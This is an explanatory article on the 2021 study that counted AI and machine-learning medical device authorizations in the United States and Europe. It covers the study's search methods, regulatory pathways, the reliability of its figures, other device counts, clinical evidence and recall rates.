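# Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger's 2021 comparison of AI medical device approvals in the United States and Europe

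## What did the study count, and how did it find the devices?

In *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA*, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) examined which medical devices built on machine learning had reached the American and European markets since 2015, and by what route. They counted 222 devices in the United States and 240 in Europe; 124 devices were in both groups. Of the American devices, 92% had come through the 510(k) pathway, which is for products similar to one already on sale.

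The study counted authorizations, meaning permissions to sell a device. Muehlematter and colleagues call them all "approvals" for simplicity, though US regulators reserve that word for their strictest route and Europe had no central agency to approve devices. An authorization does not prove that any hospital bought or used the device. The count excludes software that hospitals write and run internally without seeking permission.

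### When software is a medical device

In both the United States and Europe, whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a health problem. Two standard examples are an imaging system that gives diagnostic information about skin cancer and an electrocardiogram device that estimates the chance of a heart attack.

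Europe applied a similar test under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993). The original text covered software only when a device needed it to work. A 2007 amendment allowed software to count as a device in its own right.

That still left many borderline programs, and the European Commission's *Qualification and Classification of stand alone software* (2016) gave non-binding criteria for sorting them. Software that only stores, archives or transmits data, compresses it without loss or retrieves records by simple search is not a device. Software that does more is a device only if it works for the benefit of individual patients, which excludes medical atlases and tools for population statistics, and if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, which excludes invoicing software. So a database that holds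 a radiology department's scans is not a medical device, but a program that reads X-ray images automatically is. The criteria do not consider how much harm a malfunction could do at this stage.

According to Mondaq's *Classification Of Software As A Medical Device*, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2017 that software qualifies as a medical device if at least one of its functions uses a patient's own data to help a doctor prescribe a drug or calculate its dose. The software doesn't have to act on the body.

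### Three routes into the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For class I devices, general rules on matters such as registration, labeling and manufacturing practice are enough to assure safety. Class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type. Class III is for devices that neither set of rules can make safe enough. In 2015–20, AI developers had three main ways to get a device through this system.

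Most of the US devices took the 510(k) route. The applicant names a predicate, a device already legally on the US market, and must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to it. Under the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* guidance, the two must have the same intended use. If they also share the same technological characteristics, the new device qualifies. If the technology differs, the applicant must show that the difference raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests, software validation and clinical data can all support the claim, though most devices on this route need no clinical data, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* guidance. The agency usually decides within 90 days, and it "clears" the device if it finds the two equivalent.

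A predicate may have been cleared through a 510(k), and so may its own predicate. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), a book chapter that cites the Zurich count, traces one such chain. Arterys Oncology DL, a machine learning product that the FDA cleared in 2018 to assist with liver and lung cancer diagnosis, goes back to cardiac imaging software from 1998, which in turn goes back to devices sold before 1976. A developer could therefore claim that a product with a neural network was equivalent to products whose earliest predicates had none.

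De Novo is the route for a new kind of device that carries low or moderate risk and has no predicate to compare it with. In its *De Novo Classification Request* guidance, the FDA asks applicants to explain fully why general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Applicants must also weigh the probable benefits against the probable risks and supply clinical data where relevant.

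A company could request De Novo classification after its 510(k) submission failed for lack of a suitable predicate, or directly if it had concluded that none existed. Companies were already using both options when the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* wrote them into formal regulations in October 2021, after the study period. Once the agency grants a request, later applicants, including competitors, can cite the new device as a predicate and use the easier 510(k) route.

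Premarket approval, or PMA, is the strictest of the three. It applies to class III devices, which sustain life, are very important in preventing impairment of health, or pose a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* guidance requires the applicant to supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the agency that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, rather than show that it resembles an older product. The application contains laboratory studies and clinical investigations, including adverse reactions, device failures and tables of data for every individual subject. It generally includes at least one prospective trial, according to *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*.

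### The CE mark

In Europe, a manufacturer put the CE mark on its device to show that it met the directive's requirements. How much outside checking this required depended on the device's risk class. The Council of the European Communities had set up four classes based on the vulnerability of the human body and the potential risks of a device's design and manufacture. Manufacturers could generally assess their own class I devices and sign a declaration of conformity. From class IIa upward, they needed a notified body, an accredited and usually private organization that checks devices for a fee. For class IIa, the notified body had to be involved at the production stage. For IIb and III, it also inspected the design, and class III devices needed explicit authorization before they could be sold.

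The classification rules of the Council of the European Communities treated stand-alone software as an "active" device, the category for equipment that runs on a power source. Software for direct diagnosis or for monitoring vital processes belonged in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitored changes that could put the patient in immediate danger. The European Commission gave the example of a program that displays a patient's heart rate, which was class IIa in a routine checkup and class IIb in intensive care. Active devices that no specific rule covered belonged in class I. Tests on samples such as blood or tissue came under a separate directive, and the Zurich researchers counted those devices as well.

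Muehlematter and colleagues use "Europe" to mean the EU states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. These countries recognized one another's assessments, so a device with a CE mark could be sold in all of them without a second review.

The Council of the European Communities also let manufacturers apply to any notified body whose remit covered the device, whichever country it was in. The choice mattered because, as the European Commission acknowledged in the preamble to one of its own legal acts, notified bodies varied in competence and had "different degrees of stringency". The directive stayed in force until May 2021, when the stricter Medical Device Regulation replaced it.

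Neither the United States nor Europe had a regulatory pathway specific to AI. A neural network that flagged suspicious scans went through the same procedures as any other device of its class, so the researchers had no official category to look up and had to find the machine learning products among thousands of others.

### The search

Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger counted devices that used machine learning and were authorized between 1 January 2015 and 31 March 2020. They followed the FDA in defining machine learning as a system that can learn from training on a specific task by tracking performance measures. This definition excludes older "expert systems", which follow decision rules that people have written, though many would also call them AI.

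Marketing language made the rule hard to apply. When a company described its product only as "intelligent", "automated" or "predictive", the researchers wrote to the manufacturer to ask whether it met the rule. They excluded devices if they could not get enough information about them. They also excluded devices if they could not establish a CE-mark or registration date, which could only reduce the European count.

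The researchers began the American search with the two smaller routes, De Novo and original PMA. These had only 147 and 198 entries for the period, so they went through every one by hand.

The 510(k) route had 15,908 entries, so Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger searched it by machine in two passes. In the first, they searched the FDA's product code classification, which assigns a three-letter code to each type of device, for the words "software", "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In the second, they downloaded the public documents attached to individual 510(k) records and searched them for text patterns such as "deep learning" and "neural network*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. People then reviewed the hits from both passes.

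Europe had no comprehensive public database, so the researchers searched registers in Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Austria and Belgium, translating their keywords into the language of each. The keyword list was broader than the one used for the United States and included "app" and "information system".

Because all these sources had gaps, they then searched Factiva, a commercial news archive, for articles from August 2014 to August 2020 about devices in either market. Finally, they searched the websites of manufacturers and medical societies, along with other online sources. They did not systematically search the research literature, because published studies often leave out the name of the device or its maker.

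They ran the searches in sequence, so a device counts as new only in the first one that turned it up:

| Market | Search | Hits | New devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | De Novo and PMA entries, all read by hand | 345 | 18 |
| United States | 510(k), keywords in product codes | 2,398 | 148 |
| United States | 510(k), text patterns in records and documents | 644 | 36 |
| United States | Factiva news archive | 3,314 | 10 |
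| United States | Websites and other online sources | not reported | 10 |
| Europe | Six national registers | 3,298 | 150 |
| Europe | Factiva news archive | 5,526 | 52 |
| Europe | Websites and other online sources | not reported | 38 |

Device databases supplied 202 of the 222 American devices, or 91%, but only 150 of the 240 European ones, or 63%. The European share was lower because many private bodies made the decisions there and manufacturers' submissions stayed confidential, whereas in the United States one agency makes the decisions and publishes an entry for each. The European Commission's database was closed to the public at the time. The national registers were open, but they held only a fraction of the devices with a CE mark, according to *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*.

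The news search gives a rough idea of how much the databases missed. It found 82 qualifying devices for the United States, 72 of which the researchers already had, and 98 for Europe, 46 of which they already had. So the six registers, as searched, had missed more than half of the European devices that made the news. The count would probably have missed any device that was in none of those registers and got no press. Small companies with little publicity seem most likely to have such devices.

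### SnoreSounds

The American records were incomplete too, and Muehlematter and colleagues give the example of SnoreSounds, a program from the Maryland company Appian Medical that analyzes the sound of a patient's snoring. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, number K150102, shows that the agency received the application in January 2015 and cleared the device that November. It lists the device type as "Ventilatory Effort Recorder". That name contains none of the four product-code keywords, which probably explains why the first pass missed the device.

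The second pass covered the public documents, and what they contained depended on which filing the company chose. A 510(k) applicant must file either a summary or a "statement". A summary has to explain how the device functions and the scientific concepts behind it, and the FDA posts it online. A statement contains none of this. Under the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k) Statement*, the company instead certifies that it will make its safety and effectiveness information available within 30 days to any person who requests it. This gives anyone a right to the information, but they need to know which device to ask about.

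Appian filed a statement, so the public could read only the FDA's clearance letter and a short form on the product's use, both of which Innolitics' *SnoreSounds* page reproduces. The form describes software that aids "the diagnostic evaluation of snoring" and provides "quantitative and qualitative analysis". Neither document mentions AI, machine learning or a neural network. The form contains the word "software", but the study used that keyword only for product codes.

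The researchers found Appian Medical's SnoreSounds through Factiva, in a July 2016 news item that described neural network algorithms analyzing breathing sounds during sleep. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, also reported that the company's software used neural networks and that an engineer at the University of Queensland had developed the technology. Pai's *Appian Medical raises $580K, plans to build mobile sleep apnea therapy programs* covered the licensing deal and the company's plan to seek 510(k) clearance.

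A summary might not have solved the problem either. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* notes that FDA device descriptions rarely state that a product contains machine learning. One exception is BriefCase, a program the agency cleared in 2018 to flag head scans with suspected bleeding. Its summary mentions an artificial intelligence algorithm, so a text search could find it.

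## What did it find, and how reliable are the numbers?

Muehlematter and colleagues counted nine devices that the FDA authorized in 2015 and 77 that it authorized in 2019. The European figure rose from 13 to 100 over the same years, and in both places most of the growth came after 2017.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9 | 13 |
| 2016 | 13 | 27 |
| 2017 | 32 | 26 |
| 2018 | 67 | 55 |
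| 2019 | 77 | 100 |
| January–March 2020 | 24 | 19 |
| **Total** | **222** | **240** |
| For radiology | 129 (58%) | 126 (53%) |
| From small companies | 172 (77%) | 193 (80%) |
| For use by health professionals | 189 (85%) | 196 (82%) |

Europe's total of 240 devices is 18 higher than the American total of 222, which is too small a difference to show that Europe had more. The two searches differed, and the researchers warn that the European total may be too low. The totals also reflect different amounts of outside review. The FDA had reviewed all 222 American devices, but notified bodies had assessed at most about 155 of the European ones, because 85 were in class I, which manufacturers assess themselves.

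Radiology accounts for more than half of the devices in both markets, and its American share grew from 6 of 13 devices in 2016 to 47 of 77 in 2019. The researchers suggest that imaging data have grown faster than the number of people trained to read them, and that falling payments for scans have pushed hospitals to be more productive. Routine scanning also gives developers large datasets to train on. In the United States the next largest groups were cardiovascular devices (40) and neurological ones (21). In Europe "general hospital" devices came second with 30, compared with 2 in the United States. The researchers sorted the European devices into the FDA's specialties themselves, which may explain some of that difference.

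A "small" company had fewer than 500 employees or less than $38.5 million in annual revenue, a US government threshold for software publishers.

The published text contains a few errors, none of which changes a conclusion. It gives radiology's share of the American devices as "585" and the cardiovascular share as 58%, when 40 of 222 is 18%. The counts for large companies are also inconsistent. The researchers report 50 American devices from these companies, but only 38 on both markets and 9 on the American market alone, which makes 47.

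One of the statistical results deserves more caution. Muehlematter and colleagues tested whether a device's American pathway was related to its other traits, and found a significant link only with medical specialty (p = 0.011). They traced it to molecular genetics, where De Novo devices were more common than expected. But that specialty contained only one device, a 23andMe test for a hereditary condition called MUTYH-associated polyposis, and the researchers say they would need more devices to conclude anything. Chance is enough to explain the link, since 15 of the 222 devices were De Novo and four specialties had only one device each. The probability that at least one of those four devices would be De Novo was roughly one in four.

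Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger had expected the pathway to differ between devices for professionals and devices for patients, but they found no such difference. However, only 18 devices took a route other than 510(k), so the test could have detected only a large difference.

For Europe, they found more class I devices from English companies, and from small companies, than expected by chance. They suggest that differences between countries and notified bodies might explain the European patterns, since manufacturers could choose where to apply. That explanation doesn't fit class I devices well, because notified bodies generally had no role in that class. The search may have contributed to the English result, because it covered only six registers and one was British.

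### Were few of the devices high-risk?

Muehlematter and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the devices were high-risk, based on three American devices and two European ones, about 1% of each group. In the United States, 204 devices came through the 510(k) pathway, 15 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. In Europe, 85 devices were in class I, 95 in class IIa, 28 in class IIb and 2 in class III, the highest-risk class. Another 11 were in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood, and the researchers could not find the class of the remaining 19.

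The share of European devices that were high-risk depends on which classes are counted. In their introduction, the researchers call classes IIa, IIb and III the "high risk classes", which makes 125 of the 240 devices (52%) high-risk. Counting only IIb and III gives 30 (12.5%). In their conclusion, they count only class III.

The American figure has a different weakness, because a device's regulatory pathway is a poor guide to what the device does. Two of the three devices with premarket approval help doctors find breast cancer or other breast abnormalities. The FDA cleared MammoScreen, from the French company Therapixel, through a 510(k), though it also supports breast cancer detection. The two European class III devices help process heart scans, and a similar American product, Cardio AI from Arterys, had 510(k) clearance. The researchers point out these cases themselves.

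A single product line could even change routes. The FDA granted premarket approval to the breast-imaging program PowerLook Tomo Detection in March 2017 and gave its second version 510(k) clearance in December 2018, according to its public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The stakes for patients are unlikely to have fallen in those 21 months.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, rated devices' risk directly instead of relying on the approval pathway. They gave each of 130 American devices from 2015–20 a risk level from 1 to 4, on a scale the FDA had proposed, and put 54 (42%) in the top two levels. So although few devices in the United States or Europe fell into the strictest legal category, many could do serious harm if they went wrong.

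### Devices on both markets

The researchers found 124 devices in both markets and describe this as 27% of 462. That total adds the 222 devices authorized in the United States to the 240 authorized in Europe, so it includes every shared device twice. There were 338 different devices, and 37% of them were authorized in both markets. The shared devices made up 56% of the American group and 52% of the European one.

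Most of the devices approved in both markets came from companies outside the United States. American manufacturers supplied 126 of the 222 devices on the US market, and only 40 of those also had a CE mark. Of the 96 devices from manufacturers elsewhere, 84 had one. An American start-up could apparently get by for a while on sales in its home market alone.

Large companies were also more likely to sell in both the United States and Europe. They made 31% of the devices sold in both, but 9% of those sold only in the United States and 8% of those sold only in Europe.

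### Why did Europe come first?

Of the 124 shared devices, 80 reached Europe first and 44 reached the United States first. For the 116 that took the 510(k) route, the CE mark came a median of 137 days before FDA clearance. For the five De Novo devices, the European lead was 117 days. For the three devices with premarket approval, the FDA's decision came 18 days before the CE mark.

Muehlematter and colleagues then used a linear regression to adjust for the manufacturer's country and size, the medical specialty, the intended user and the American pathway. The adjusted European lead over 510(k) clearance was 166 days (p < 0.001), and leaving out the outliers gave similar results. They call the 166 days a median, though a linear regression normally estimates a mean.

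They suggest the explanation is that European review was decentralized and relatively less rigorous. They cite an FDA report on 12 devices that were authorized only in Europe and later proved unsafe or ineffective. The report is weak evidence here because the FDA was writing about a rival system, and a collection of failures doesn't show how often that system failed.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence. It studied high-profile new devices, such as cardiovascular ones, that companies had introduced in the European Union. Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues* gives the main figures. Of 309 devices, 206 had reached both markets, and 63% of those had reached Europe first, close to the 65% in the Zurich study. Of the devices introduced first in Europe,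 27% (62 of 232) later had safety alerts or recalls, compared with 14% (11 of 77) of those introduced first in the United States.

In Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), Hwang and colleagues link the difference to timing, arguing that devices that come to market earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. That fits the idea of a more permissive Europe. But the two percentages are raw rates, and the European group includes devices that never reached the United States. The study also did not separately analyze machine learning software, whose failures may be quite different from those of a heart implant.

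Muehlematter and colleagues present their explanation as one possible reason and write that "more analyses are necessary" before anyone can draw conclusions from evidence. Their data consist of pairs of dates, and several explanations would fit them.

The most important alternative explanation for the earlier European approvals is that companies filed in Europe first. The gap between two authorization dates equals the time between the filings plus any difference in the length of the reviews. Suppose a company files in Europe in January and in the United States in June, and each review takes four months. Europe then authorizes the device five months earlier, slightly more than the median gap in the study, regardless of how strict either review was.

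Fierce Biotech reports that companies typically sought the CE mark first because Europe dealt with high-risk devices more quickly. The order of filing was therefore partly a response to the difference in regulation, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate. Geography may also matter, since two-thirds of the shared devices came from companies outside the United States. Many of these companies were European and had an obvious reason to file at home first. The regression adjusts for country of origin but does not include filing dates.

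FDA review times for 510(k) devices could be calculated, since the agency publishes the date it received each submission. Europe has no equivalent public record. The 85 class I devices generally had no outside review in Europe, and the researchers don't report how many of the shared devices were in that class. If many were, much of the lag could be the time the FDA took to review devices that had no outside review in Europe. That would support the view that Europe asked for less, but it wouldn't show how strict the notified bodies were.

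The lag for AI devices was also short by the standards of the field. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, studied 10 cardiovascular interventions involving 27 newly CE-marked devices and found that Europe led by three to seven years. The difference is probably partly because most 510(k) submissions need no clinical data, so developers usually had no long trial to finish before applying to the FDA. If laxer European review fully explained Europe's lead, the lead should be longest where the FDA demands the most evidence. The three devices with premarket approval show the opposite, but they are too few to be conclusive.

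The study's time window also reduced the number of shared devices and the measured lag between their authorizations. Both authorizations had to fall within the same five and a quarter years, so a device that got its CE mark in 2013 and FDA clearance in 2016 would not count as shared. Neither would one that reached Europe in late 2019 and the United States in late 2020. Of the 240 CE marks, 119 dated from 2019 or early 2020, so many European devices had had little time to get US authorization by the cut-off. The European dates could also have lowered the measured lag, because the researchers used a registration date where they had no CE-mark date, and registration may come later.

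The comparison also leaves out the 98 devices that were only on the American market and the 116 that were only on the European one. These were most of the devices in the study, and their makers had chosen a first market too. If they are included, Europe was the first or only market for 196 of the 338 devices, or 58%, compared with 65% (80 of 124) of the devices on both markets.

Outsiders had little evidence with which to test the explanation directly. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a systematic review, found only one report that directly compared European and American recalls. A consulting firm had written it with funding from AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, and it had not been peer reviewed. The same review describes an attempt to get information, including clinical data, from the manufacturers of 192 devices that had been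 withdrawn or recalled in Britain. Only four manufacturers supplied it. Notified bodies were no more forthcoming. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which one treats clinical data as commercially sensitive. Without this information, outsiders can compare what happened to devices after authorization but not how carefully they were checked beforehand.

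### Other counts of the American devices

Several other groups have counted the American devices, with very different results.

Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020), in *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, found only 64 devices, although the period they covered began five years earlier, in January 2010. They searched seven news, journal and professional websites for announcements of FDA decisions, then checked each device on the FDA's site. They included a device if the FDA, the company or another public source described it with a term such as "deep learning" or "artificial intelligence". The FDA's announcements used such terms for only 29 of the 64.

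The search method probably explains most of the shortfall. The Zurich researchers found 82 American devices in their news archive, not far from 64. The other 140 came from FDA databases and websites. Many medical devices get no press coverage, or coverage that never mentions machine learning. Benjamens and colleagues acknowledged that their database might be incomplete and their search terms too narrow, and they invited readers to submit missing devices.

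Wu and colleagues describe their 130 devices as "all" of those the FDA approved from January 2015 to December 2020. That is 92 fewer than the Zurich total, even though the period is nine months longer. They worked from the FDA's published summaries, so they could not include devices without one, such as SnoreSounds, and could easily have missed devices whose summaries don't mention AI. They needed the summaries to study how companies had tested their products, so the 130 devices are better treated as a sample for that purpose than as a complete count.

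The FDA's own list has 226 entries dated within the Zurich study's period, compared with the study's 222. The count of 226 comes from the version of the list with decisions up to the end of September 2025.

| Count | Period | Devices | Entries on the FDA's list for the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamens and colleagues | January 2010–1 March 2020 | 64 | 232 |
| Muehlematter and colleagues | January 2015–March 2020 | 222 | 226 |
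| Wu and colleagues | January 2015–December 2020 | 130 | 310 |

The mix of pathways also looks similar. Of the 226 entries, 213 are 510(k) clearances (94%), 10 are De Novo and 3 are premarket approvals. Radiology's share is 64%, slightly above the study's 58%.

The Zurich total is about right, but its close match with the FDA's list is partly luck. Each entry on the list is an authorization, and one product can have several. BriefCase, Aidoc's scan-flagging program, appears four times within the period, as does SOZO, a device from ImpediMed. The study and the list also include different devices. The study has more devices than the list for 2015, 2017 and 2018, and fewer for 2016, 2019 and early 2020. These yearly differences mean that at least 10 of the study's devices are missing from the list, and at least 14 entries on the list have no counterpart in the study.

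The FDA's list is also an incomplete record to check the study against. The FDA states that the list is not comprehensive and is based mainly on AI-related terms in public summaries and on device classifications. It omits two of the 29 devices that Benjamens and colleagues confirmed from FDA announcements: Medtronic's Guardian Connect, which predicts changes in blood glucose, and the 2017 version of EnsoSleep, which helps diagnose sleep disorders. Benjamens and colleagues also counted two heart-rhythm features from Apple, but the list has no Apple entry from before October 2021.

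The FDA keeps adding entries for past years. Its original list, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 75 for 2019, and the later version has 80. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that a September 2026 update brought the whole list to 1,614 entries, so the figure of 226 may have changed again.

The two counts may also not be fully independent. The FDA built the original list partly from published resources and manufacturers' materials. SnoreSounds is on the later version even though its public FDA documents contain no mention of machine learning, so the agency must have learned about it some other way, possibly from the Zurich study. None of these other counts covers Europe, so they can't be used to check the figure of 240.

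## How much clinical evidence stood behind the devices?

Muehlematter and colleagues recorded each device's maker, authorization date, intended use and route to market, but not how the maker had tested it, so their 2021 study doesn't show how much clinical evidence stood behind the devices. They wrote only that the information in the FDA's public summaries and statements was "vague and scarce", which made machine learning devices hard to identify and left their limitations unclear.

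Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the study. Within a day of its publication, Kayser-Bril wrote in *Medical devices using AI/ML are poorly regulated*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that the researchers had found only five cases out of 462 in which manufacturers "had to demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of their devices". The five are almost certainly the three American devices with premarket approval and the two European ones in class III.

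Nearly all the devices avoided the strictest checks, as Kayser-Bril said, but the researchers did not claim that the other 457 authorizations required no proof. De Novo applicants and 510(k) applicants with new technology also had to satisfy the FDA on safety and effectiveness. In Europe, general safety and performance requirements applied to every class of device.

A pathway also sets only the minimum evidence required, and companies can submit more. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices authorized by July 2023. They found that 53 had prospective data, which researchers collect after planning the study. Only 23 of the 691 had taken a route other than 510(k), so at least 30 of the 53 had gone through 510(k), which requires no clinical data for most devices.

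European risk classes are no better as a guide to the clinical evidence behind a device. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found similar products in different classes, including programs that detect blocked arteries in the brain or abnormalities on chest X-rays. A class I product needed no outside review, but its maker may have tested it as thoroughly as the maker of a competing class IIa product.

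### What American companies reported

Most testing of these devices is retrospective, in which the developer runs the software on existing data, such as scans from a hospital archive. This is quick and can show how often the software is right, but no doctor or patient acts on the results. In a prospective study, researchers plan the study before collecting data from new patients, which gives a better idea of how well the software works in ordinary clinical practice. A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software, so researchers can tell whether the software made a difference.

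The closest evidence on the American devices in the Zurich count comes from Wu and colleagues, whose 2021 analysis covered the FDA's summaries of 130 devices from almost the same period. They found that 126 had undergone only retrospective testing.

Lin and colleagues covered more devices and found that many summaries omitted basic information. For 323 of the 691 devices, the summary did not give a study design. Six of the other 368 reported a randomized trial. The 1.6% in the paper's abstract is a share of those 368 devices, and the share of all 691 is 0.9%. Where companies gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. Only three devices had data on patient outcomes, a category that included vital signs as well as survival.

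*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices on the FDA's list. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same devices, reports that 505 had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. For the other 180, the public documents didn't make clear whether there was one. "Clinical performance study" is a broad category here and includes retrospective tests.

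Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the 510(k) summary pages of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of trials. They found registered trials for 34 devices. Of those trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint, and three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. A quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants.

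This method cannot fully support the title's claim, and "at least three" would be a safer reading than "three". The search would miss a trial if the company left its registration number out of the summary, or if the trial began after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues also could not open every summary in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Lin and colleagues had already found 53 devices with prospective data on a list half as long, though not all such data come from registered trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues also describe all 34 trials as prospective in their abstract but class four as retrospective in a table.

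### Published research on European products

European authorities publish no equivalent of the FDA's summaries, so researchers there have had to rely on the scientific literature. Van Leeuwen and colleagues identified 100 radiology products that had a CE mark by April 2020. They searched PubMed and the makers' websites, asked the makers for papers, and found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of the products.

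They sorted the papers on a six-level scale that two researchers, Fryback and Thornbury, had devised for medical imaging in 1991:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does the software work technically, and could it be of clinical use? |
| 2 | How accurate is it on its own? |
| 3 | Does it improve or change the doctor's diagnosis? |
| 4 | Does it change treatment or follow-up? |
| 5 | Does it change the patient's health? |
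| 6 | Is it worth the cost to society? |

Most papers (65%) addressed level 2. Only 18 of the 100 products had any evidence at level 3 or above. Companies had funded or co-written about half of the papers.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the exercise with 173 products on sale in March 2023. The share with peer-reviewed evidence had risen to 66%, and the share with evidence at level 3 or above to 31%.

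The 2020 shortfall was partly due to how new the products were. About two-thirds of those in the first review had been on sale for less than two and a half years. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%, so many products had their first paper only after hospitals could already buy them. The type of research changed less. Papers at level 3 or above made up 22% of the first group and 24% of the newer one. The share with a prospective design fell from 19% to 16%, a difference that could be due to chance.

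The evidence for eye care software looks similar. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found 36 programs for analyzing eye images, 35 of them authorized in the EU. Seven had no published evidence. The other 29 had 131 studies between them, but the software affected patients' care in only 11 of these, and only one was a randomized trial.

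### Why the percentages differ so much

| Study | Devices | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, US | Any prospective testing in FDA summaries | 4 (3%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 305, US, with timing reported | Prospective data in FDA summaries | 53 (17%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, US | Any clinical performance study on the FDA's website | 505 (56%) |
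| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, US | A registered trial with a link in the FDA summary | 34 (2.5%) |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | 100, Europe, radiology | A peer-reviewed paper | 36 (36%) |
| Antonissen and colleagues | 173, Europe, radiology | A peer-reviewed paper | 66% |
| Ong and colleagues | 36, mostly Europe, eye images | A peer-reviewed paper | 29 (81%) |

The results range from 2.5% to 81% mainly because the researchers counted different things, so the table doesn't show that European products had better evidence than American ones. When Lin and colleagues searched the literature by device and company name, they found peer-reviewed research for 272 of their 691 American devices (39%), close to van Leeuwen's figure. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only papers from the registered trials, so they report publications for just 12 of 1,357 devices.

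Definitions affect these counts as much as sources do. MedTech Dive reported on a 2024 study by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, which looked at 292 devices with validation data and classed 148 (51%) as prospectively tested, three times the share in Lin's study. Chouffani El Fassi's team counted any test in patient care as prospective, as well as any that used data from after the start of a trial. They also found 22 devices with randomized trials, compared with six in Lin's study.

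The American figures, 3% in Wu's study and 17% in Lin's, don't form a trend either, because Lin's devices go back to 1995 and probably include most of Wu's. Lin and colleagues found no difference in the balance between prospective and retrospective data when they compared devices from before 2021 with later ones. The two European radiology reviews are easier to compare with each other because the second followed the method of the first.

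### Predicates without AI

A 510(k) device can also rest on older evidence, through its predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In some radiology and hematology chains of predicates, the last one with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology, and the researchers regard these changes as a safety concern.

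A good example is Arterys Oncology DL, a 2018 program for liver and lung cancer whose chain of predicates goes back to cardiac software from 1998. The organ, the disease and the technology all changed along that chain. Each applicant had to compare its product only with the predicate it named, so nobody had to compare the 2018 neural network with the 1998 software. Proof that the older program worked on hearts would be little evidence that the newer one could find a tumor in a liver.

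Such devices may still have been tested, because the FDA can ask for performance data when the technology changes. The chain shows what the company compared its device with, but not how much testing the company did.

The pattern continued in 2024. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied the 168 devices that the FDA authorized that year. The 510(k) devices among them relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which (35%) had no machine learning. That share may be too high, because the researchers counted any predicate missing from the FDA's AI list as lacking machine learning, and the list is incomplete.

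### Recalls

Recalls might reveal whether weak testing let faulty products through. A recall can be a repair or a software fix as well as a withdrawal from the market. Three groups matched the FDA's AI list with its recall records in 2024 and found that companies had recalled about one device in twenty: 43 of 903 in Ren's study, 40 of 691 in Lin's, and 60 of 950 in Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

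Lee and colleagues found that 79 of 182 recall events (43%) fell within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds.

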